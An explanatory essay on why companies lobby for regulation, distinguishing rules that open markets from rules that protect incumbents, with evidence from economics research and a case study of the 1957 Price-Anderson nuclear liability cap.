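# When companies ask to be regulated: rules that open markets and rules that protect incumbents

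## What a company can gain from being regulated

Companies mostly lobby to loosen the rules they work under, but some ask for new ones. In December 2018, while the administration was cutting federal regulation on principle, the Axios article *Yes, some companies actually want to be regulated* (2018) listed eight American industries that wanted more of it. Drone companies wanted permission to fly out of the operator's sight and over people, which Amazon needed to deliver parcels by air. Carmakers asked Congress to allow self-driving vehicles with no steering wheel, which federal law prohibited. General Motors, which planned to launch at least 20 all-electric models by 2023, proposed something close to a national sales mandate for electric cars. Cryptocurrency firms wanted regulators to say which digital coins were securities, and Microsoft wanted legal limits on facial recognition. Telecom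 and internet companies had come to support a federal privacy law. Brokerages were waiting to learn what would replace an Obama-era rule on their duties to clients. Some of the biggest oil and gas producers wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate methane, the main component of the gas they sell.

These companies wanted different things from regulation. A drone delivery company needed a new rule to operate legally. An oil company could continue its existing business without a methane rule, but according to Axios it wanted one to gain an advantage over smaller producers and greater public acceptance of natural gas.

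An *enabling request* is a firm's request for a rule that removes a legal obstacle to its market, such as a ban, legal uncertainty or unlimited liability. An *entrenching request* is a firm's request for a rule that benefits it by burdening or excluding competitors. Both terms describe the source of the firm's gain, not whether the rule is good for anyone else, since an enabling rule can allow a dangerous product to be sold and a methane rule that burdens small drillers can still reduce emissions.

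### Permission, clarity, liability and the patchwork

The simplest thing a company can gain from a rule is permission. If the law forbids a product, the company can't bring it to market, however careful the company is. It can seek an exemption or waiver, which is case-by-case permission to do what the general rule forbids, and that may be enough for a trial. But a company that plans thousands of flights or cars will usually want the general rule changed, because an agency can refuse the next waiver.

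In other markets, the law neither forbids the product nor explicitly permits it. Cryptocurrency firms were in this position in 2018. Axios reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had published one report and brought a string of charges against fraudsters, and that the tax authority had said nothing since a short memo in 2014. Such firms lack legal certainty, the ability to know in advance what the law permits and what happens if they break it. Certainty can be valuable even when the rule is unwelcome, because a firm can budget for a known cost.

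*A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that technology companies seek rules mainly to reduce their own legal risk, and that harming competitors is at most a secondary reason. The post relies on research by Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who built an index of policy uncertainty from newspaper coverage and found that higher uncertainty was associated with lower investment and employment in sectors such as defense and healthcare. Their finding supports the idea that uncertainty is costly, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would bring the investment back.

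*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of medical device to American regulators spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval than the companies that followed. By a rough estimate, a delay of that length costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so officials' need to understand a new device probably doesn't fully explain the delay. One plausible reading is that the first companies also had to find out what the agency required.

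Regulation can also limit what a company owes after an accident, an amount nobody knows beforehand. Axios suggested that companies may feel safer letting government draw the lines around controversial technologies, partly to limit their own liabilities. The law has two main ways to do this. A *liability cap* limits the damages a firm must pay after an accident, and a *safe harbor* shields a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. A cap may protect careful and careless firms alike, while a firm has to earn a safe harbor by its conduct. Insurers and lenders care a great deal about the worst case, so a cap can decide whether a project goes ahead even when an accident is very unlikely. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

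Companies that sell nationwide also complain of a *patchwork*, meaning that one product must satisfy different laws in different states. They usually want *preemption*, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. In the United States, preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which state law must yield to federal law. Verchick and Mendelson explain that Congress can displace state authority or leave room for it. If Congress leaves room, the company must follow the federal law as well as the state laws. A company that complains of a patchwork is therefore asking for a federal rule and an end to the state rules, and it may benefit more from the end of the state rules.

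Axios' *Why privacy regulations are no longer a pipe dream* (2018) described technology giants that had once warned that privacy rules would break their business but now wanted Congress to draft bills. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had just told Congress that his company supported legislation. According to the article, the companies thought rules were coming anyway and wanted to preempt the ones that states were writing. AEI similarly explains Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps as a preference for one set of compliance costs and lawsuits over fifty.

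### Trust

A product can be legal everywhere and still fail to sell because buyers can't judge its quality. George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can close a market altogether. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars withdraw them and the average quality falls too, so no cars sell at any price. If both sides could see the quality, and the buyers had enough money, trade would create an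 average of half a unit of value per car.

Buyers judge sellers as a group, so an honest seller who spends more on quality mostly raises the reputation of the whole group. Akerlof lists some institutions that counter this problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and the licensing of doctors and barbers, and he says that government intervention may in some cases leave all parties better off. He also notes that such private institutions can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". A lemons problem alone does not justify a rule, however. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum quality standard in such a market may or may not be socially desirable.

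Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, goes further than Akerlof. In *Confidence Games* (2010), he argues that regulation in some sense makes marketplaces possible. He is writing about approval regulation, which requires a producer to go through a submission process, during which it may test the product. The product cannot be sold until the state, at its discretion, grants the right to sell it. The model case is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

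Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. A firm has a product of uncertain quality. It can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or withdraw it. The regulator can veto the product and has a higher standard than the firm. In an invented example that fits the model, the firm's private experience is three successes in ten trials, an estimated quality of 0.30, and the regulator requires 0.32. One successful test raises the estimate to four in eleven, about 0.36, which is enough for approval. A weaker product, with two successes in ten, would reach only 0.27 after one successful test and would need a second to reach 0.33. Without the regulator, the firm would have tested less, because the product already met the firm's own standard.

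A disagreement about standards therefore produces information that makes buyers less uncertain about product quality. In the model, they buy more as a result, even if they don't mind risk and even if approval hardly improves average quality. The model has only one firm, takes prices as given and leaves out many of the costs of approval, and Carpenter and colleagues say it does not by itself justify setting up an FDA for other products. It shows how approval could create confidence but doesn't measure how often it does.

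Regulation can leave a company paying for tests it would rather have skipped. Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" suggests why a company might ask for it anyway. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, a maker of good products gains if its competitors have to run the tests too.

### The same restraint for everyone

A company can afford some kinds of caution only if its competitors are cautious too. If it spends six more months testing, it loses sales to a company that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. A request for such a rule is hard to classify as either opening a market or protecting incumbents. The company benefits because the rule imposes costs on its competitors, which resembles entrenchment, but it bears the same costs and may only want to be careful without going out of business.

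Less innocently, a regulation can take the place of an agreement among producers to restrain output. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, consider producers who would all profit if they all produced less, though none will cut back alone. A regulation that raises the cost of their last, most expensive units leads them to cut output, which raises the price of everything they still sell. In one of the paper's cases, the producers gain more from a rule that raises their own costs than from one that raises their competitors' costs.

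### The case for suspicion

Many economists would assume that an industry asking for rules wants protection. George Stigler gave the classic statement of this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The usual name for this is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article.

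Stigler names four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, powers over substitute and complementary products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because it draws newcomers who share it. Stigler uses this to explain the American quotas on imported oil. By his figures, they cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Control over entry avoids this problem by keeping newcomers out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. His example of power over substitutes is the railroads, which used state regulation to fight competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad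 stations, and so competed with the trains, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler's explanation of why voters tolerate regulation that favors producers draws on the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation. A small group of producers can organize, lobby and pay for campaigns, while consumers are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of what a rule costs them.

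Stigler thought politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, so the biggest firms do not simply get what they want. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. His famous sentence is also too strong. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

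A firm can also profit without shutting competitors out of the market. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe a large firm that gains an advantage by making its competitors' costs rise more than its own. Unlike predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, this strategy requires no early losses and is profitable even if nobody leaves the market. Their example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the large firm.

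The condition for success is simple to state: the rule must raise the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The price depends on what happens to producers' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In the simplest case that Salop and colleagues work out, where all producers respond equally to price,

price rise = ΔMC / (1 + ε_D/ε_S),

where ΔMC is the average rise in marginal cost, weighted by market share, and ε_D and ε_S measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price. Say a rule adds $4 to marginal cost and the two responses are equal. The price goes up by $2. A firm whose own average cost rose by $1 is then about $1 a unit better off, and a competitor whose average cost rose by $5 is about $3 a unit worse off.

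Much of the cost of compliance is a lump sum. A legal department and a set of reports cost roughly the same whether a firm sells a thousand units or a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A lump sum doesn't change the cost of the next unit, but it can determine whether a small firm enters the market.

When Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations, he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that their representatives sometimes feared the economists would succeed in getting rid of those rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them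 because the bars are their competition. The combination is so strong because the Baptists can be entirely sincere, but we can't tell from their sincerity who profits from the law.

Yandle's oldest example is the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London dimensions. He counts it as protection from competition. But a standard width is also a decent remedy for Akerlof's problem, because a buyer who can rely on it doesn't have to measure every bolt.

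### One rule that does both

Salop and colleagues concede that a regulation can both make consumers better off and enrich a group of producers. Drug approval is a likely example. Carpenter treats it as the model case of a rule that builds confidence. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts in his restatement of Stigler that some rules may do good on balance, but adds that large, established firms bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. He says much the same of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

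*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides some direct evidence on the burden. When the FDA eased its rules for certain established types of medical device, more firms entered, prices fell for the procedures that used those devices, and innovation increased, most of all among smaller firms and those with little experience of regulation. This doesn't refute Carpenter, because doctors had presumably already learned to trust established devices, so approval could add less to their confidence.

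In a hypothetical example, a large firm will earn $100m if it can operate, but there is a 30 percent chance that a court or an agency stops it, in which case it loses $200m. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or $10m. A new rule would cut the chance of a stop to 5 percent and cost $10m to obey, raising the firm's expected value to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 − 10, or $75m. An entrant one fifth the size would earn $20m or lose $40m, with the same odds and the same compliance cost. The rule would raise its expected value from $2m to $7m, so at this compliance cost the rule benefits both firms.

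| Cost of obeying the rule | Large firm's expected value | Entrant's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10m | $2m |
| $10m | $75m | $7m |
| $15m | $70m | $2m |
| $18m | $67m | −$1m |
| $75m | $10m | −$58m |

If compliance costs more than $15m, the entrant is worse off than with no rule, and above $17m it will not enter. The large firm still gains at any compliance cost below $75m. The difference arises entirely because the fee is flat. If the $10m fee were scaled to firm size, the entrant would pay $2m and end up with $15m, a fifth of what the large firm gets.

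The table also leaves out what the large firm would earn if the entrant stayed out. The $18m rule costs the large firm $8m more than the $10m rule, but it keeps the entrant out. If having the market to itself is worth more than $8m, the large firm will prefer the more expensive rule, even though both rules equally reduce its risk of being stopped.

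## How to tell an enabling request from an entrenching one

Companies rarely admit that they want a rule because it will hurt a competitor. US federal law requires them to report the subjects they lobby on and how much they spend, but not whether they support a bill. In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) therefore had to infer which listed companies had lobbied for climate rules and which against. They identified 28,290 climate-related reports among 288,596 filed from 2001 to 2025, and sorted them by the party to which the company's executives or lobbyists mostly gave money. Public statements would have been a poor guide, since ExxonMobil, Glencore and Stellantis, they note, made green pledges while quietly lobbying against climate action.

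Even a candid company may have mixed motives. It can need a rule in order to operate and still prefer the version that its smaller competitors can't afford. It's more useful to look at facts that outsiders can check, and six questions cover most of them:

1. Did a legal obstacle exist before the company asked for the rule?
2. Does the rule make it easier or harder than before for new firms to enter?
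3. Do small firms and challengers support it?
4. Does the company accept duties that cost it something?
5. Does it still support the rule once there is binding text?
6. What happened to entry and prices afterwards?

### The law before the request

If a request is enabling, the company should face a visible obstacle before it starts campaigning for the rule. This might be a statute that forbids the product, a refused permit, an enforcement action or an insurer that won't write a policy. The drone companies of 2018 clearly faced such an obstacle, while the oil companies that wanted a methane rule did not.

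Legal uncertainty is harder to verify than a ban, since any company can claim it. Some of the better evidence that uncertainty can be a real obstacle comes from medical devices, where the first company in a new category waits longer for approval than later entrants. Stern (2014) reports this finding in a dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, that covers 847 high-risk devices in 249 FDA product codes, submitted between 1977 and 2007.

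Stern could separate unfamiliar technology from unfamiliar requirements because the FDA sometimes puts a familiar device under a new code. It approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it gave new codes to some redesigned models. The first device under a new code still waited longer for approval, even though reviewers had known the technology for years. Among cardiovascular devices, being first in a code added roughly five to seven months, and new technology added no measurable further delay.

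Stern then looked at the effect of four guidance documents the FDA published between 2008 and 2010 on how it would judge certain cardiovascular devices. For drug-eluting stents, which release medication to keep an artery open, average approval time fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. When she matched devices that received guidance with similar ones that didn't, her most conservative estimate was a reduction of 6.1 months, or about 41 percent. The exact size is uncertain, because only 15 of the 64 applications in the affected categories came after the guidance, and the FDA had chosen which devices to cover. The later journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, also reports that guidelines meaningfully shortened approval.

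The guidance was a fairly pure enabling rule. It gave companies legal certainty, and later entrants benefited from it as much as anyone. If anybody lost, it was the pioneers, who had paid to find out what the agency required, while their competitors now got the answer for free.

However, a company that faces a real legal obstacle needs some rule, though not necessarily the one it requests. It can ask for an end to a ban together with conditions that only it can meet. A company that faces no legal obstacle may still have a legitimate reason to want a rule. In Akerlof's used-car market, every sale is legal but nobody buys because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. A seller of good cars could therefore want a quality standard without wanting to exclude anyone who meets it.

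### Entry compared with what?

Whether a rule makes entry easier depends on what the law allowed before. Even a very expensive license makes entry easier if the product was banned, but the same license makes entry harder if the product was already legal. Almost any rule requested by a company whose product is banned will therefore pass this test.

It also helps to compare the company's proposal with the cheapest rule that would have removed the same obstacle. If the proposal costs more, the extra cost needs a separate justification, and if nobody can say what safety it adds, it becomes more plausible that the company wants to keep out smaller firms. In practice, people disagree about which adequate rule is cheapest, and the company usually knows more about this than the legislature does.

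Making entry harder may also do more good than harm. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. Testing raised the cost of entry and delayed it, but buyers also learned from it which devices worked. In their estimated model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

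Newer work on Europe concentrates on delay. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the claim that slow approval under the EU's current device rules reduces innovation rested until recently on companies' own accounts. It also describes a 2026 economic model in which slow approval discourages development because the patent runs while the company waits. In that model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and concerns the length of the wait more than uncertainty about the rules.

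### Who pays more than whom

Support from small firms is good evidence against entrenchment, since they would presumably notice a rule that was going to drive them out. They may welcome clear guidance in particular because they can't afford to be the first to work out the requirements. In Stern's data, small private firms made up 7 to 17 percent of the first entrants in new cardiovascular device categories and 14 to 23 percent of later entrants, depending on how she defined such firms. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is consistent with this explanation.

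Opposition from small firms is harder to interpret. In some markets, the lack of a rule holds back large companies. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, people from pharmaceutical and device companies said that the lack of relevant regulation kept cautious incumbents from taking part. A startup willing to operate in a legal gray area could reasonably oppose a rule that brings those incumbents in, even though the rule would increase competition. Many small firms also have no lobbyist, so little can be inferred from their silence.

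How much a rule costs a firm relative to its competitors may be a better thing to look at than the firm's size. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) argues that firms support costly climate rules when the rules cost their domestic competitors more. In the paper's model, two firms make campaign contributions to a policymaker, who chooses how strict regulation will be, and then the firms compete in the market. Regulation raises both firms' marginal costs, but by different amounts. The firm with the smaller increase gains market share, and if the gap is wide enough, that gain exceeds what the rule costs it.

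Kennard tested this on lobbying for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but stalled in the Senate. She used geography as a proxy for what the bill would cost each firm, since cutting emissions would be more expensive in regions that burn a lot of coal. Firms whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill.

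The aluminum industry shows how this can work. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminum, and producers can't pass on higher costs because the metal's price is set on the world market. Alcoa nevertheless campaigned for the bill. Long-term contracts supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter in Missouri, which bought electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

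Alcoa's case also shows the weakness of asking whether a company accepts duties that cost it something. A costly commitment is more credible than a speech, but a company may gladly pay some costs of its own to raise its rivals' costs. The relevant comparison is between what the duty costs the company and what it costs competitors, relative to their size. A duty to do what the company already does costs it almost nothing and may be expensive for everyone else.

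The broader lobbying data fit Kennard's argument. Leippold and colleagues found that electric utilities dependent on coal and gas lobbied more against climate policy, while those reliant on nuclear power lobbied more for it. But this pattern would also appear if each utility considered only its own costs. Kennard's evidence is more informative because she measured how the rule would affect competitors.

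### When the bill has a text

Supporting regulation in general commits a company to very little. Once a bill says who must do what, by when and with what penalty, the company has to decide whether it can accept those terms. The public pledges of companies like ExxonMobil show how much a company's general support for regulation can differ from its position on a specific bill.

But a company's continued support for a bill shows only that its request for regulation was sincere. Alcoa, BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar belonged to the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies that published draft legislation, and according to Kennard the Waxman-Markey bill followed that draft directly. Alcoa supported the binding text, and it also stood to gain an advantage over its competitor Noranda. A company that wants to burden its competitors has good reason to keep supporting a bill that would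 do so, especially if it helped write the bill.

A company that withdraws support for a rule it asked for may have been bluffing, but legislators may also have changed the bill or drafted it badly. It helps to check which clause the company objects to, whether it offers a workable replacement, and what position its trade association takes, since a company can oppose a rule through its association without doing so in its own name.

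A company's change of position can be the most revealing evidence. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electric utility, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the standard was harder on its biggest competitors, whose natural gas plants were older and less efficient. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard.

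### Entry and prices afterwards

Outcomes depend on when we measure them, though they seem like the most objective test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 websites through that year. They visited each site repeatedly as if from France and recorded which outside vendors it used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement.

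They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500 for four equal firms (4 × 25²) and 10,000 for a monopoly. If every vendor loses the same proportion of its customers, the index doesn't change. It rises when small vendors lose a larger proportion of their customers than large ones do.

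One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors, and the concentration index for the whole market had risen from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors, it rose by 25 percent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

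Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one, so consent pop-ups probably weren't the cause. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because their products are better or because their better compliance reduces the website's own legal risk. A rule can therefore favor big firms without imposing any extra duties on small ones, an effect that someone who read only its text would miss.

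By the end of 2018, however, the overall index was back where it had started. Of the four largest categories, only advertising was still more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. The case that the GDPR had helped the largest firms was therefore much weaker in December than in June. Even the December figures are uncertain, because vendor use had been growing for years, there was no clean control group, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also had no data on prices, so they could describe the structure of the market but not what customers paid.

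### Why profit does not prove capture

None of this shows that Google or Facebook wanted the GDPR. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people make this leap far too often, from who gained to who was responsible. Their definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated shift away from the public interest, brought about by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

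- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry's profit from a rule does not by itself establish any of these. The industry may gain by coincidence, from a regulator's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, which would make nearly every law look captured.

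Their example is a limit on cotton dust in American workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped seeking changes to the limit once they had complied, and he presumed that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. He may be right, but the rule could also have survived because the public supported it or because American institutions make any rule hard to change. Motive doesn't settle the question either, because every request for regulation would look suspicious if judged by motive alone.

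This is a demanding standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for decades, probably comes closest to meeting it in the United States, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter has proposed in ProMarket that we look to the statutes Congress has passed, which works reasonably well for judging an agency but not when the company is asking for the statute itself.

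Capture and entrenchment are different. Alcoa's support for a carbon cap looks entrenching, but if the cap would have served the public, it wasn't capture. Capture can also occur without entrenchment. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets rules weakened at the public's expense. One of their examples is the preemption of state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies exempted the banks they supervised from those laws. A request of that kind can remove a real legal obstacle, make entry easier and win the support of small firms, while harming the people the state laws protected. The six questions are about competitors, so a request can do well on all of them and still harm the public.

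### Which tests deserve the most weight

The best-supported test is to compare costs. Kennard's results and the histories of Alcoa and Xcel all suggest that we learn more from what a rule costs a company's competitors than from what the company is willing to pay. The questions about entry and costly duties are therefore much more useful when we ask them together, and "competitors" should include large firms with old equipment as well as startups.

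The test of whether companies faced an obstacle before they asked for the rule comes next. Stern's work shows that unclear requirements can delay a product by months and that a regulator can fix this without burdening rivals, although her results on guidance come from a few kinds of heart device. Judging a rule in retrospect requires measuring its outcomes more than once, but outcomes come too late to help a legislature vote on a bill.

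The evidence is thinner for the other two. Whether small firms support a rule is informative mainly when they do, and a company's continued support for a binding text is better evidence that its promise was sincere than of who will profit. For a bill still under debate, the most reliable approach is probably to establish what the law already prevents, then estimate what the proposed text would cost each competitor.

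## Nuclear power and the limit on liability of 1957

Before 1954 the US government owned every reactor in the country and bore the risk of an accident. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and operate reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. But a company could owe unlimited damages if its reactor contaminated the surrounding countryside, and the Act also required it to shield the government from claims over nuclear material leased from the AEC.

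While Congress was still debating the 1954 Act, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that an accident could cost more than all the assets of a contractor or an insurance company, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). He wanted companies to buy what insurance they could get and the government to cover the rest. He admitted that his proposal fitted badly with industry's calls for less government control.

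### An accident too large to insure

In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything then known in industry. They worried most about third-party liability, meaning claims from people and businesses outside the plant. Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, and nuclear power had almost none. By May 1956 they had organized three pools that together could offer about $60 million to $65 million of cover per plant, when no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

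Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that this wasn't enough. A victim could sue the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty part, as well as the operator. Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said in 1955 that his company was big enough to go ahead anyway, though smaller ones might not be. A year later, at a closed seminar with members of Congress, he said the company would build its reactor but wouldn't load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they wouldn't even start building. Time magazine reported in 1956 that industry had committed more than $150 million to five plants but had none under construction, and named the lack of liability insurance as the big obstacle.

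There are reasons to discount some of this testimony. In 1955 Detroit Edison, Westinghouse and Yankee Atomic were willing to wait and see what coverage the insurers would offer. A panel that advised Congress concluded in January 1956 that it would be at least two or three years before the lack of insurance delayed anyone. When the first version of the bill failed that summer in a fight over a different reactor bill, industry representatives assured the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay wouldn't slow their projects. Strauss later told President Eisenhower that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass.

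In March 1957 McCune explicitly threatened that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant, which it was building for Commonwealth Edison in Illinois, unless Congress passed a law that session. General Electric's other civilian nuclear contracts had the same exit clause.

That month Congress also received the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which estimated how much harm a reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote most of it. They imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts of electrical power, about 30 miles from a major city, that failed after 180 days of operation. In the worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped into the air. They estimated that this would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and do between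 $500,000 and about $7 billion of property damage, depending on the weather and particle size.

The probabilities were much less certain. Some experts refused to estimate them. Others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the study warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". With the most pessimistic probability, 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the average would be three deaths a year nationwide. That average is low, but a single accident would still bankrupt a company.

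### How the Act worked

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which takes its name from Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, as *Public Law 85-256* (1957). For a large power plant, it worked like this:

1. The operator had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, then about $60 million.
2. The AEC agreed to pay claims above that amount, up to another $500 million per accident.
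3. Everyone's combined liability stopped at the sum of the two, about $560 million. If claims exceeded it, a federal court could divide the money among the victims.
4. The protection covered the operator and "any other person who may be liable", which included designers, builders and parts suppliers.

Lawyers call the last feature channelling, because claims end up with the operator's insurance and indemnity whoever was at fault. Under the 1957 Act, victims could still sue a manufacturer, and they still had to prove fault where state law required it. But if a faulty valve caused $300 million of damage, the insurers would pay $60 million, the AEC $240 million, and the valve maker nothing. In WASH-740's $7 billion accident, victims would recover about 8% of their losses unless Congress voted more.

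James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee in charge, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, according to Mazuzan and Walker. The figure wasn't based on any damage estimate. The AEC had proposed that the government cover everything above private insurance, with no ceiling, because it saw no sound way to choose one and because victims would then be fully compensated. Anderson thought such an open-ended promise would alarm colleagues who worried about the budget. The companies had asked for complete indemnification, so the AEC's version would have removed their obstacle at least as well as the capped one.

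### Who pays now

Congress has since moved most of the cost from the government to the industry. A 1966 amendment made it easier for victims to win lawsuits by requiring operators to waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. In 1975 Congress required every reactor owner to contribute $2 million to $5 million after an accident at any plant. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) explains that a 1988 amendment preempted state lawsuits over nuclear accidents and replaced them with a single federal action.

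The table compares the original arrangement with the split that Chief Justice Warren Burger described in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion and with the amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of payment | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the plant | about $60m | $140m | $500m |
| Contributions from all large reactors | none | $315m | up to $15.8bn |
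| Federal government | $500m | $105m | no fixed amount |
| Limit on liability | about $560m | $560m | about $16.3bn |

Owners can now be required to contribute up to $165.9 million for each of 95 reactors, including a 5 percent surcharge, but no more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Collecting the full amount could therefore take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress gave the government another 40 years, until the end of 2065, to bring new reactors into the system.

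Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the pool. Their operators need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for damage above the insured amount, up to a liability limit of $560 million. A company that builds a very small reactor therefore gets terms close to those of 1957.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Chet Holifield, the committee's only dissenter in 1957, called the bill a substantial subsidy and accused its supporters of obscuring this with talk of protecting the public. Prices at the time give some support to his claim of a subsidy. The government charged at most $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output. At the AEC's rough ratio of four kilowatts of heat to one of electricity, Dresden would have owed about $24,000 a year for $500 million of cover. Private insurers had quoted it $250,000 a year for a much smaller amount of cover, and their minimum price for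 each additional $1 million was $1,000. At that minimum, $500 million would have cost $500,000 a year, about twenty times the government's fee.

With WASH-740's numbers, however, a $500 million payment at a probability of one in 100,000 a year has an expected cost of $5,000 a year, well below the fee. The industry benefits more from having no one liable for damage above the limit. A $7 billion accident would leave about $6.4 billion uncovered, an expected cost of $64,000 a year per reactor at the same probability. At one in a billion, it's about $6. This part of the subsidy therefore varies by a factor of ten thousand across the range of probabilities the experts gave. Insurers also charge extra for risks they can't measure, which is probably a large part of why their prices were so far above these expected costs.

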